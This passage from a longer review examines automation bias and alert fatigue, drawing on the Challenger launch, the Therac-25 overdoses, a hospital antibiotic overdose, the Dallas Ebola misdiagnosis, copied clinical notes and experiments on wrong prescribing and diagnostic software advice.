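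Few studies come close to that standard, and their results conflict. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* followed alerts about drugs and kidney function for three years. Prescribers who received up to 20 of them overrode 70% on average, and those who received more overrode 90.5%. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in patients, since doctors who receive many kidney alerts may already know their patients' kidney problems well. But reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. A 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found that clinicians overrode more when one patient triggered several alerts, but not when their overall workload was higher or when they had seen the same alert before. If alerts simply wear people down, repetition should have increased overrides.

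Doctors may also sort alerts by how serious they look. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital where 54% of "warning" alerts stopped the prescription, compared with 1% of "reminder" alerts. This selective attention works only if the software puts the dangerous cases at the right level.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

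The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a failed O-ring, one of the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that in the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned that cold weather endangered these seals. NASA had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, so the rarity of real faults can't explain why the warning failed.

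The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for some nine years and argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a mistake, not calculated misconduct. The usual explanation had been that NASA's managers, under schedule and budget pressure, knowingly overrode the engineers. Each time engineers found O-ring damage, they worked out a cause and fixed it, for example by adding a heat-resistant putty. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk (Hond, *Columbia Magazine*). Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal when no disaster follows. On the night before the launch, the engineers didn't have enough data on cold weather to persuade managers who had accepted O-ring damage for years.

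The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the *Challenger* disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the programme would still have had a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

Some critics explain the launch decision differently from Vaughan, contending that Morton Thiokol's senior managers worried about how recommending against a launch would affect their bid for a new booster contract, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Allan McDonald, the company's most senior representative at the launch site, also described untruthful behaviour by some people at NASA and at his own company. That behaviour came in the days and months after the disaster, so it shows people protecting themselves, but not necessarily that they had known the launch was unsafe. The concern about the contract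 is harder to dismiss, but it is compatible with Vaughan's explanation, because a manager who wants to launch has an easier time if everyone already regards O-ring damage as routine. Vaughan also doesn't deny that there was pressure to keep to the schedule. A summary by AHRQ PSNet (2005) presents the causes she identified, including a tendency for each part of the organisation to keep its knowledge to itself, as additions to that pressure.

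Before 1996 the leading academic explanation was groupthink, in which members of a group put harmony above criticism. Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* lists some of the signs, such as NASA's overconfidence and its treatment of the contractor's engineers as outsiders. Groupthink may help explain how the managers handled the objections, but Vaughan's account better explains why they had accepted O-ring damage on earlier flights. It is less able to explain why the engineers, who had also tolerated that damage, still objected. Perhaps the unfamiliar cold made them reconsider the seals.

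Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about complacency also applies to "normalisation of deviance". Organisations tolerate many departures from their rules that never lead to an accident, and people tend to apply the term only after a disaster. Vaughan partly avoids this problem by tracing what NASA treated as acceptable before anyone knew the outcome. But she studied one organisation and did not compare it with programmes that accepted similar damage and came to no harm.

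### The Therac-25 overdoses

Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, saw warnings that were frequent, hard to understand and almost always harmless. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine delivered six massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' records. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had relied on software for many safety functions that mechanical devices performed in earlier machines.

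Some of the machine's error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. After a fault that the software classed as minor, the screen showed "treatment pause", and the operator could press P to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. At one clinic, an average of 40 low-dose faults occurred on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety. She had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

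In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shut down five seconds into a woman's treatment. The screen showed an "H-tilt" error, "no dose" and a treatment pause. The operator pressed P to proceed, which was standard procedure, and the machine shut down again. After the fifth pause it locked, and a technician found nothing wrong with it. The woman complained of a burning sensation in her hip. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

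AECL couldn't reproduce the fault, but it blamed a switch, modified the machines and told hospitals that the changes had made them at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip that December, the staff considered her heating pad as a cause. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of AECL's assurance, they hadn't believed it was an overdose. Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make the machine end treatment after a dose-rate fault instead of pausing, but the company only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

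More is known about two accidents in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator was about to treat a man's back with an electron beam. She typed "x" for X-rays, which most patients received, noticed the slip and quickly changed it to "e". The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", so she turned on the beam. The machine paused the treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of the 202 she had requested, and she pressed P to proceed.

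The man had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor broken. The man went to the door and pounded on it. Simulations later indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died five months later. A physician who examined him on the day of the accident suspected only an electric shock, and the centre kept treating patients with the machine until evening.

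AECL's engineers reportedly said an overdose was impossible, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another man, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning and ran into the room, but the beam had already given him a fatal dose.

Fritz Hager, the centre's physicist, then worked with her until they could produce the error at will. It occurred if she corrected the entry quickly enough, which she could do because she had done the job for a long time. The turntable then moved to the position for electrons, while the beam kept its settings for X-rays, which need about 100 times as much current.

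Alert fatigue only partly explains these accidents. In March the operator ignored the malfunction message, but she also trusted a dose reading that indicated an underdose, which made a second attempt look safe. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant the dose was either too high or too low, but the centre's documents did not make this clear. Given what she knew, pressing P was sensible. The more serious failures were AECL's design, its denials, and the decision to treat a patient whom nobody could see or hear. Heeding the message would have spared him only the second exposure, since the machine displayed it after the first.

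### Thirty-nine pills in San Francisco

In 2013, a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave 16-year-old Pablo Garcia about 39 times the intended dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. He had come in for a colonoscopy and should have taken one 160-milligram pill that evening. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the people involved and centered his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case.

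The error began with a default unit on the order screen, according to *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* in The Doctor Weighs In. The doctor entered 160, meaning milligrams, but the software treated it as milligrams per kilogram of body weight and calculated a dose of 38.5 pills. A pharmacist also had to approve the order, but neither the doctor nor the pharmacist stopped it. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the software produced so many alerts about trivial matters that clinicians often overrode them, and that it didn't distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. Colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ PSNet, a small example of doctors teaching one another to ignore warnings as a normal way of working.

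A robot then filled the order as written, packing the pills into sealed packets with barcodes. In *The downsides of automating health care*, the physician who writes as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) notes that a pharmacist counting the pills by hand might have wondered about the number.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer confirmed a dose of 39 pills. She thought the boy might be on some kind of research programme, and she unwrapped the pills and gave them to him. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he later complained of anxiety, confusion and feeling "numb all over".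 He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

A barcode scan can show that a pill matches the order, but not that the order is right. Levitt seemed to have several confirmations: the order, the pharmacist's approval, the robot's packets and the scan. But the robot and the scanner had only used the number in the order, so they provided no further evidence that it was right. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because "we’ve gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

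Robert Wachter doesn't want hospitals to go back to paper. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says patients are far safer with computers than without them. Wider evidence supports him. AHRQ PSNet's guide attributes a marked fall in prescribing errors to electronic ordering, largely because it standardises doses and removes mistakes caused by poor handwriting. One overdose that a paper order would probably have prevented doesn't outweigh these benefits.

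### What ignored alarms and trusted orders have in common

Dismissing an alert shows too little trust in a computer, and giving 39 pills because a scanner approved them shows too much, but both can happen because people have stopped looking at the case when they see an output. The doctor and the pharmacist didn't check whether the dose was right for the boy because alerts so rarely pointed to a real problem. People who accept orders unread because they are usually correct skip the same check, since it so rarely finds a mistake.

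Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each check skipped without harm makes the next one easier to skip. That loop would produce either habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* gives a similar account of drug alerts, in which doctors get into the habit of overriding alerts because of the false ones and then overlook the true ones.

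This explanation doesn't cover every ignored alarm. Suppose a doctor overrides a penicillin alert because she knows that her patient has taken penicillin for years without a reaction. She has considered the case, using more information than the software did. The computer would record the same click if she had never read the alert, so override rates can't distinguish the two situations. Many of the allergy overrides that reviewers approved were probably like hers.

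Other doctors dismiss alerts without reading them and are still right to. An alert that a drug isn't on the preferred list often concerns cost or supply, so ignoring it carries little risk. Reading 100 alerts at 30 seconds each would also take 50 minutes of a doctor's day. The alert about Garcia's dose was well worth reading, but the doctor couldn't have known that without reading the others too. Her habit was reasonable for most alerts but disastrous for this one, which reflects worse on the software than on her.

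False alarms can even make people look harder. The students in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues responded to them by relying on their own view of the images. But they had to judge every image anyway, whereas a doctor can click past an alert and finish the prescription without looking at anything else. NASA is a different exception, because the warning signs did prompt its engineers to examine the O-rings after flights and analyse the damage. However, the engineers became willing to accept more damage.

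The explanation also fits some cases of over-trust badly. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a patient whose doctor had ordered Dilantin, a seizure drug. The screen on the ward's automated drug cabinet listed diltiazem, a heart drug, at the same dose. The nurse noticed that the screen and the patient's medication record disagreed, but trusted the screen and gave the diltiazem. Staff discovered the error the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. Levitt had also noticed that something was wrong. Both nurses looked at their cases and had reason to doubt the computer, but trusted it anyway.

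## Templates and copied notes in medical records

Doctors and nurses write hospital notes in electronic records that supply much of the text, through templates and tools that copy sentences or whole notes from earlier days. Trusting this text too much is automation bias only in the extended sense, but it can still distort a doctor's judgement. A prepared record determines which questions staff ask, fills in normal findings by default, and repeats old statements as if they were current.

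### One symptom in three notes

The record of the man whose jaw aches when he climbs stairs could omit his most important symptom in any of these ways. If a nurse fills in the toothache template, which has no box for pain on exertion, she may not ask about it and he may not mention it. Every box on the finished form has an answer, so it looks complete, and a doctor reading it can't tell whether the man has no pain on exertion or nobody asked.

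Suppose the nurse does ask, and types "worse on stairs" into a comment field. The doctor's template opens with "no chest pain, no breathlessness, no pain on exertion", and the doctor has to delete whatever doesn't apply. She is thinking about the patient's teeth and signs the note without changing it. The record now contains a false statement that she never decided to make, and the nurse's comment contradicting it is on another screen.

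A week later the man comes back. The ache now starts while he is sitting still, which is a more dangerous sign if the cause is his heart. Another doctor copies the first note, updates the date and the blood pressure, and leaves in "comfortable at rest", which was true a week ago. Anyone who later opens the record sees two doctors who seem to agree, although the second copied the first doctor's note.

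### The travel history in Dallas

In September 2014, a nurse in Dallas entered Thomas Eric Duncan's recent travel in his medical record, but the physician treating him did not act on it. Duncan had arrived from Liberia five days earlier, during the largest Ebola epidemic then known. Chevalier, Chung and colleagues (2014) report in *Ebola Virus Disease Cluster in the United States* that American hospitals had treated only four Ebola patients before him, all diagnosed in West Africa.

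The staff of Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital had received warnings about Ebola. Daniel Varga, chief clinical officer of the group that owns the hospital, described them to Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Daniel Varga* (2014). In late July the group circulated an advisory in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, asked clinicians to consider Ebola in anyone with a fever who had recently travelled to an affected country. On 1 August hospital leaders received an email reminder that the emergency record included a travel question for every patient.

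*Delayed diagnosis, then workplace infections*, a timeline compiled from hospital and CDC data, describes Duncan's first visit. He reached the emergency department at 10:37 p.m. on 25 September and reported abdominal pain, dizziness, nausea and a headache. His temperature was 100.1°F (37.8°C). The triage nurse didn't ask about travel because the screening procedure did not yet require it. At 12:33 a.m. another nurse asked and typed "came from Africa 9/20/14". The software prompted her to tell the physician in person, but she did not. The physician questioned Duncan and recorded that he was a "local resident" who had not been in contact with anyone ill.

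A scan found nothing of concern, though some blood results were slightly abnormal. At 3:02 a.m. Duncan's temperature was 103°F (39.4°C), which was marked with an exclamation point in the record (Schmall, 2014, *Ebola patient's temperature spiked*). Half an hour later it was 101.2°F, and at 3:37 a.m. the physician sent him home with antibiotics for sinusitis.

The Dallas Observer's *Thomas Eric Duncan's Fever Was in Range for Ebola During His First Hospital Visit* reports that one physician's note described Duncan as "negative for fever and chills". Templates often supply such wording, but nobody has shown that a template supplied it here, and it may repeat what Duncan told the physician.

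Duncan came back by ambulance on 28 September with diarrhoea and a persistent fever. Within fifteen minutes a doctor had noted that he came from Liberia and ordered an Ebola test. He died on 8 October. Two nurses who had treated him caught the virus and recovered, and health officials monitored 177 people who had been in contact with one or more of the three patients.

Schmall lists four accounts of the first visit that the hospital gave in four days. On 30 September it said that Duncan hadn't told staff he had been in Africa, and on 1 October that a nurse had known but hadn't told the rest of the team. On 2 October it blamed its record software. Health Data Management's *Ebola Misdiagnosis by Texas Hospital Leads to EHR Changes* reproduces that statement, which describes "a flaw" in how the physicians' and nurses' parts of the record interacted. The travel question was in the nurses' part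 because it was meant to help them give flu vaccines, and the answer did not automatically appear in the physician's usual screens.

On 3 October the hospital withdrew this explanation. It said the travel history had been available to the whole team, including in the physician's workflow, and that there had been no flaw. Its spokespeople declined to explain what had changed. Two weeks later Varga told Congress that the hospital had made mistakes in treating Duncan and had given the public some inaccurate information.

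An independent panel reported on the case in 2015. Its five members were paid only travel costs, according to KUT's *Independent Review Says Texas Health Presbyterian Was Not Prepared For Ebola* (2015). Monegain's *Expert panel on what went wrong at THR* quotes the panel's findings at length. All clinical staff could open the travel history, but a physician had to leave the standard assessment screen and look in the section on flu screening. The information was available but hard to find, which largely reconciles the hospital's last two statements. The nurse hadn't told the physician about the travel to Africa because she had already recorded it. The panel concluded that the team "apparently relied too heavily on communication through the electronic health record".

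### Software, communication or diagnosis

There is good evidence that the software was at fault. Besides the awkward location of the travel history, the panel found that the answer "Africa" triggered no automatic alert and that nothing in the system prompted staff to ask again (quoted in Health Data Management, *EHR Challenges at Texas Hospital Led to 2014 Ebola Misdiagnosis*). The physician later wrote that travel information was "not easily visible in my standard workflow" (Dallas Observer, *Presby Would Like the Media to Please Stop Rehashing Its Ebola Crisis*). He had hired an attorney before answering and had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the panel's description of the screens supports him. However, the software did prompt the nurse to speak to him, and he opened the record after she had made her entry, although nobody can establish which parts he read.

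The nurse might have made up for the design by reading her entry aloud to the physician. It mentioned only Africa, where most countries had no Ebola, so he would still have needed to ask which country. The physician said that if he had known Duncan came from Liberia, he would have called the CDC and begun an evaluation for Ebola, as CBS News reported in *Dallas doctor explains why he sent Ebola patient home*. Duncan's sister and fiancée maintain that he told staff he was from Liberia. The quick response on 28 September suggests that knowing the country would have been enough, but by then Duncan was sicker and had arrived in an ambulance.

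The physician could also have asked about travel himself. The panel found that he didn't think it mattered for these symptoms, and that when he asked where Duncan was from, he got a different answer from the one the nurse had heard. He also missed the fever of 103°F recorded in the chart, which the panel thought should have led to another examination before discharge. Two doctors who reviewed the file for the Associated Press said the fever and abnormal test results might have meant an infection, mild dehydration, early diabetes or nothing at all, according to KSL. They would have considered Ebola only if they had also known his travel history. *Ebola US Patient Zero*, a 2014 paper on the case, accepts that medical records have serious usability problems but argues that records are no substitute for basic history-taking.

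The staff also overlooked an automated warning. The hospital scored each patient on signs of inflammation throughout the body, and Duncan's score rose to three out of four, which meant high risk. The score appeared on an electronic board visible to the whole team, but nobody involved in his discharge acknowledged it. Relias Media quotes an emergency nursing specialist who blames a lack of training in the scoring system. The panel also found that the department's leaders had focused more on a new trauma programme and patient satisfaction than on safety.

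The hidden travel history mattered because the nurse didn't mention it and the physician didn't ask. "Over-reliance on the record" describes the nurse's conduct fairly well, since she treated an entry as a message that the physician had received. It describes the physician's conduct less well, because he missed a true statement in the record rather than believing a false one. The team also relied too little on the one automated assessment it had, so the case is poor evidence for automation bias in the strict sense.

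### Copied text in intensive care

Copying causes the opposite problem to the one in Dallas, because it puts false statements where readers easily find them. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) analysed 60,127 daily notes from one hospital's intensive care unit. The record software stores the origin of each character, so the researchers could distinguish between text that doctors had copied, text that doctors had typed or dictated, and text that a template had inserted.

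Between 2017 and 2022, the share of copied text in notes by residents, who are doctors in specialist training, rose from 42% to 56%. The share that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Their notes also grew by 21%, and the median over the whole period was about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. Senior doctors wrote much shorter notes, and the share of copied text in them didn't change.

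A reviewer then checked the copied text in 173 notes that residents wrote in 2022 against orders, drug records, scans and laboratory results. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86%). Grattan and colleagues sort the errors into omissions, commissions and temporal errors. Here, "omission" and "commission" refer to mistakes in a text, whereas in automation research they refer to a person's response to an aid.

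| Error in the note | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | 61% | The patient has an order for ampicillin, but the plan doesn't mention it |
| Commission | 143 | 28% | The note says staff are withholding quetiapine, but the patient is still getting it |
| Temporal (outdated) | 58 | 11% | The note says staff are stopping dobutamine, but they have restarted it |

These figures are a rough estimate from one reviewer at one hospital. The reviewer couldn't verify what patients had said about their symptoms, so the true number of errors may be higher. It may also be lower, because the reviewer couldn't see the typed and templated text, and some apparent omissions may be facts the resident had typed elsewhere in the note.

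The study also can't show that copying causes more errors than typing, because nobody checked the typed text. Notes with a larger copied share had no more errors of omission or commission than other notes. They did tend to have more outdated statements, as expected if residents forget to update yesterday's text, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

Notes with a larger share of templated text tended to have fewer outdated statements (−0.19), as did notes with a larger share of typed text (−0.18). Templates may keep notes current, for instance by importing the latest laboratory results. But the templated, typed and copied shares add up to 100%, so a note with more templated text usually has less copied text, and the reviewer looked for errors only in copied text. The result may therefore reflect only the smaller amount of copied text, rather than a separate benefit of templates.

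Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students at a university health centre in Oregon, all of whom said that copying can make notes less accurate. Some admitted forgetting to update what they had copied. They kept copying because it saved time, and one called it "a survival mechanism". Copying can also prevent errors, since a doctor who pastes in a radiologist's report can't mistype it.

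*Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to mistakes once they are in the record. A surgeon and a sociologist spent about 100 hours watching surgical staff at one hospital. A resident had recorded that a patient's feeding tube was out, but thought he had also copied in the previous day's note, which said the tube was still in place. One surgeon read that a wound had been "closed with staples", which he knew was false because he never uses staples on skin. He didn't have time to correct the note, and he didn't tell its author.

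Lee and colleagues divide the surgeons into "passive acceptors", who use generic templates and leave small errors alone, and "active editors", who correct them. The same surgeon could accept more on a busy shift and edit more in a complicated case. More experienced surgeons tended towards passive acceptance. Both groups blamed billing rules for much of the excess text. A surgeon who had designed the department's templates said he listed a skin examination separately because otherwise it wouldn't count.

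### Documented and observed examinations

Default text is hard to check afterwards because a chart doesn't show whether a doctor listened to a patient's heart before signing "heart sounds normal". Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) solved this in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* by having observers follow nine emergency medicine residents through 180 consultations at two hospitals, record the conversations and note each step of the physical examination. The residents believed the study was about how they used their time.

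The notes listed questions about a median of 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, but the recordings covered only 5. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. In 55% of the notes, the resident had included a statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that statement, the recordings confirmed 54%. Observers confirmed 53% of the verifiable physical examination entries.

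The unsupported entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers couldn't confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. This suggests the residents examined what seemed relevant and recorded the rest without examining it.

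That habit is fairly safe when the first impression of the patient is right. The man with the aching jaw would be in danger if his pain were labelled "toothache", because his heart would then seem irrelevant. Among patients with ear, nose and throat complaints, observers couldn't confirm 2 of the 7 recorded heart and lung examinations, though seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

Berdahl and colleagues couldn't test whether templates produced the false entries. Payment rules that rewarded long notes may have encouraged them, and residents can type false statements without a template. The observers may also have missed some examinations, and all nine residents came from one training programme.

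In the intensive care study, 10% of the notes contained a physical examination that the resident had copied entirely from another author. A reader cannot tell whether the resident examined the patient and found nothing different.

### From a wrong record to a misled reader

A false statement in a note harms a patient only if someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it. Readers can also look at the patient, the drug chart and the monitor. The surgeon who read about the staples wasn't misled, and another surgeon noticed a wrong diagnosis in a note on rounds and told the team to correct it. A nurse practitioner told Lee and colleagues that nobody would read her whole note, so she took more care over what she said on rounds. If many readers rely so little on notes, the errors do less damage than one would expect from their number, but true statements also go unread, as Duncan's travel history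 did.

Grattan and colleagues did not study whether the errors affected care. They cite earlier work that associates heavily duplicated notes with readmissions and with infections caught in hospital. Sicker patients stay longer and accumulate more notes to copy from, so the association is weak evidence that copying harmed them.

There is better evidence that a short label from a colleague changes what doctors do. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (2023), Ly, Shekelle and Song studied 108,019 US veterans with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lungs. For about 4% of the patients, triage staff mentioned heart failure when they recorded the reason for the visit, before the physician saw the patient.

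Physicians tested patients labelled "heart failure" for a clot less often than patients without the label, by 4.6 percentage points, when the overall testing rate was about 13%. When they did test, they took about 15 minutes longer. They also diagnosed fewer clots in the emergency department, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the count included clots found later. This suggests that the label delayed some diagnoses and that the labelled patients weren't simply at lower risk. The later figures are imprecise, though, and staff may have written "heart failure" for patients who looked more like typical heart failure cases.

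All of these patients did have heart failure, so the label was true, but it apparently misled physicians by giving them an explanation before they had looked for others. This is anchoring on a colleague's words, and it can happen without a machine. A diagnosis that several doctors have copied forward could have a stronger effect. Testing this would require an experiment in which doctors assess the same patient after reading one original note, several copies of it, or no earlier diagnosis.

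### The case for structure

The only mention of Africa on Duncan's first visit came from a question on a form. The physician's less structured conversation with him led to the entry "local resident". The form was badly placed and meant for another purpose, but without it the record might have contained no travel history. The hospital responded by adding more structure. According to Varga, staff began asking about travel when a patient first arrived in the emergency department, and a yes triggered a warning with instructions.

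Checklists can reduce omissions when people use them while doing the task. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga, Bader and colleagues had 17 operating-room teams manage 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest. Each team had checklists for some emergencies and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

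Results in real hospitals are more mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals that introduced one. Neither study had a control group of randomly chosen hospitals without the checklist, so other changes may have affected both results. Some staff in Ontario may also have ticked the boxes without making the checks.

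The design of a template affects what doctors write down. In *The effect of electronic health record software design on resident documentation*, Rodriguez Torres, Huang and colleagues (2017) reviewed the charts of 331 patients whom residents had assessed for dry eye, looking for 30 items from a professional guideline. On average, residents recorded between 67.4% and 73.6% of the items, depending on the version of the record software. But Berdahl and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution, because a fuller note doesn't prove that the doctor examined the patient more thoroughly.

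Good templates can also make notes shorter. Grattan and colleagues cite *A prescription for note bloat* (2018), in which hospitals reduced excess text with a template that limited automatic filling and with training in how to use it. Their own intensive care unit had no such programme, and on busier days its residents used more templated text and wrote longer notes.

Daily safety checklists are meant to make doctors reconsider basic care, such as feeding and pain relief, so they lose their value if doctors copy the answers. In the intensive care notes, 86 of the 521 copying errors were in this checklist.

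## Wrong automated advice in diagnosis and prescribing

Many doctors use software that makes its own assessment of a patient, such as by interpreting a heart tracing, marking suspicious areas on an X-ray or warning that a drug is dangerous. Trusting such software too much is automation bias in the strict sense, unlike trusting a template too much. In experiments, doctors make many more errors when the software is wrong. Yet in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, such software improved breast cancer screening. These results are compatible, largely because real software is wrong much less often than the versions researchers use in experiments.

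### Heart tracings and early mammography software

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and the machine that records it often also prints a computer's diagnosis. One common diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, so a false diagnosis can harm the patient.

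*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2004 study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. Unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10% of cases. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers Swedish primary care, where software diagnosed one of these two conditions in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of these errors uncorrected (40%), a larger share than in the 2004 study, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they didn't need.

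These doctors were treating real patients, so they had good reason to be careful. But neither study compared them with doctors who read the same tracings without the computer's diagnosis, and some of them might have misread the tracings anyway. Both studies also started from diagnoses the software had made, so they can't show how often doctors missed atrial fibrillation because the software hadn't mentioned it.

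Early mammography software put marks, called prompts, on parts of a breast X-ray that might show cancer, but it sometimes left a cancer unmarked. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 film readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the prompts visible. The researchers chose the cases so that the software's output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same mammograms without prompts and found more of the cancers. The gap was largest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. A difference in skill between the groups could explain a general gap, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap was largest for those cancers.

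The experiment followed a British trial in which the software seemed to have no effect on how many cancers readers found. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a closer analysis of the trial, which found gains and losses that depended on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. The software improved most readers' detection of the easier cancers by less than two percentage points. The six best readers' detection of the difficult cancers fell by about 15 percentage points when they used it. Six readers are a small group, and the researchers chose the cutoff between groups after seeing the data. Still, software can evidently change individual readers' decisions even when its average effect is zero.

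### How often doctors switch to a wrong answer

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias: a systematic review*, searched 13,821 papers from health care and other fields and found 74 that met their criteria. Most research on clinical software showed that it improved performance overall. But when its advice was wrong, it raised the risk of an incorrect decision by a relative 26%. If doctors working alone got 30% of a set of cases wrong, they would get about 38% wrong with bad advice.

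The same three researchers measured switches directly in a 2014 experiment, *Automation bias: empirical results assessing influencing factors*. They gave 26 British general practitioners 20 invented prescribing cases. For each one, the doctors chose a drug, saw the software's advice and could then change their choice. The advice was wrong in six cases.

The doctors' first choices were right 50.4% of the time and their final choices 58.3%. They switched from a wrong choice to a right one in 13.1% of all cases and from a right choice to a wrong one in 5.2%, but right advice was also more than twice as common as wrong advice. If their first choices were right about half the time in both sets of cases, they abandoned about 34% of their right choices when the advice was wrong and corrected about 38% of their wrong choices when it was right. On that assumption, the doctors could hardly tell good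 advice from bad, and they gained from the software mainly because most of its advice was good.

### Correct, wrong and missing prescription alerts

The most complete experiment on prescribing alerts is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). In it, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees each worked through nine invented cases on simulated prescribing software. Each case gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

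Lyell and colleagues gave each student nine cases. In three, the software warned only about the dangerous drug. In another three, it missed the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one. In the remaining three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew that nothing was checking their prescriptions. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference built into the software and believe it over an alert if the two disagreed.

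| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. Wrong alerts raised the share of missed dangers by 28.7 percentage points, but students missed almost half of the dangers even without software. More than 60% of the omissions in the last column might therefore have happened anyway. The commission errors are more likely to be due to the wrong alerts, because students who saw no alert about a safe drug rarely left it out.

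The experiment can't separate the effect of a missing alert from that of a false one, since the two always occurred together. Every case contained exactly one dangerous drug. A student who had noticed this might have dealt with the false alert, assumed it was the case's one problem and stopped looking. A doctor whose software only fails to give a warning sees no false alert that could mislead them in this way.

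Correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 cases, counting both kinds, and wrong alerts caused about 86. At these rates, alerts would reduce the total number of errors unless they were wrong in more than a third of cases. If only missed dangers count, correct alerts prevented 41 errors per 100 cases and wrong alerts caused 29, so alerts would help unless they were wrong in more than 59% of cases.

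Real software needs to be much better than this, because most real prescriptions contain no dangerous drug for a correct alert to catch.

### Students who opened the right page

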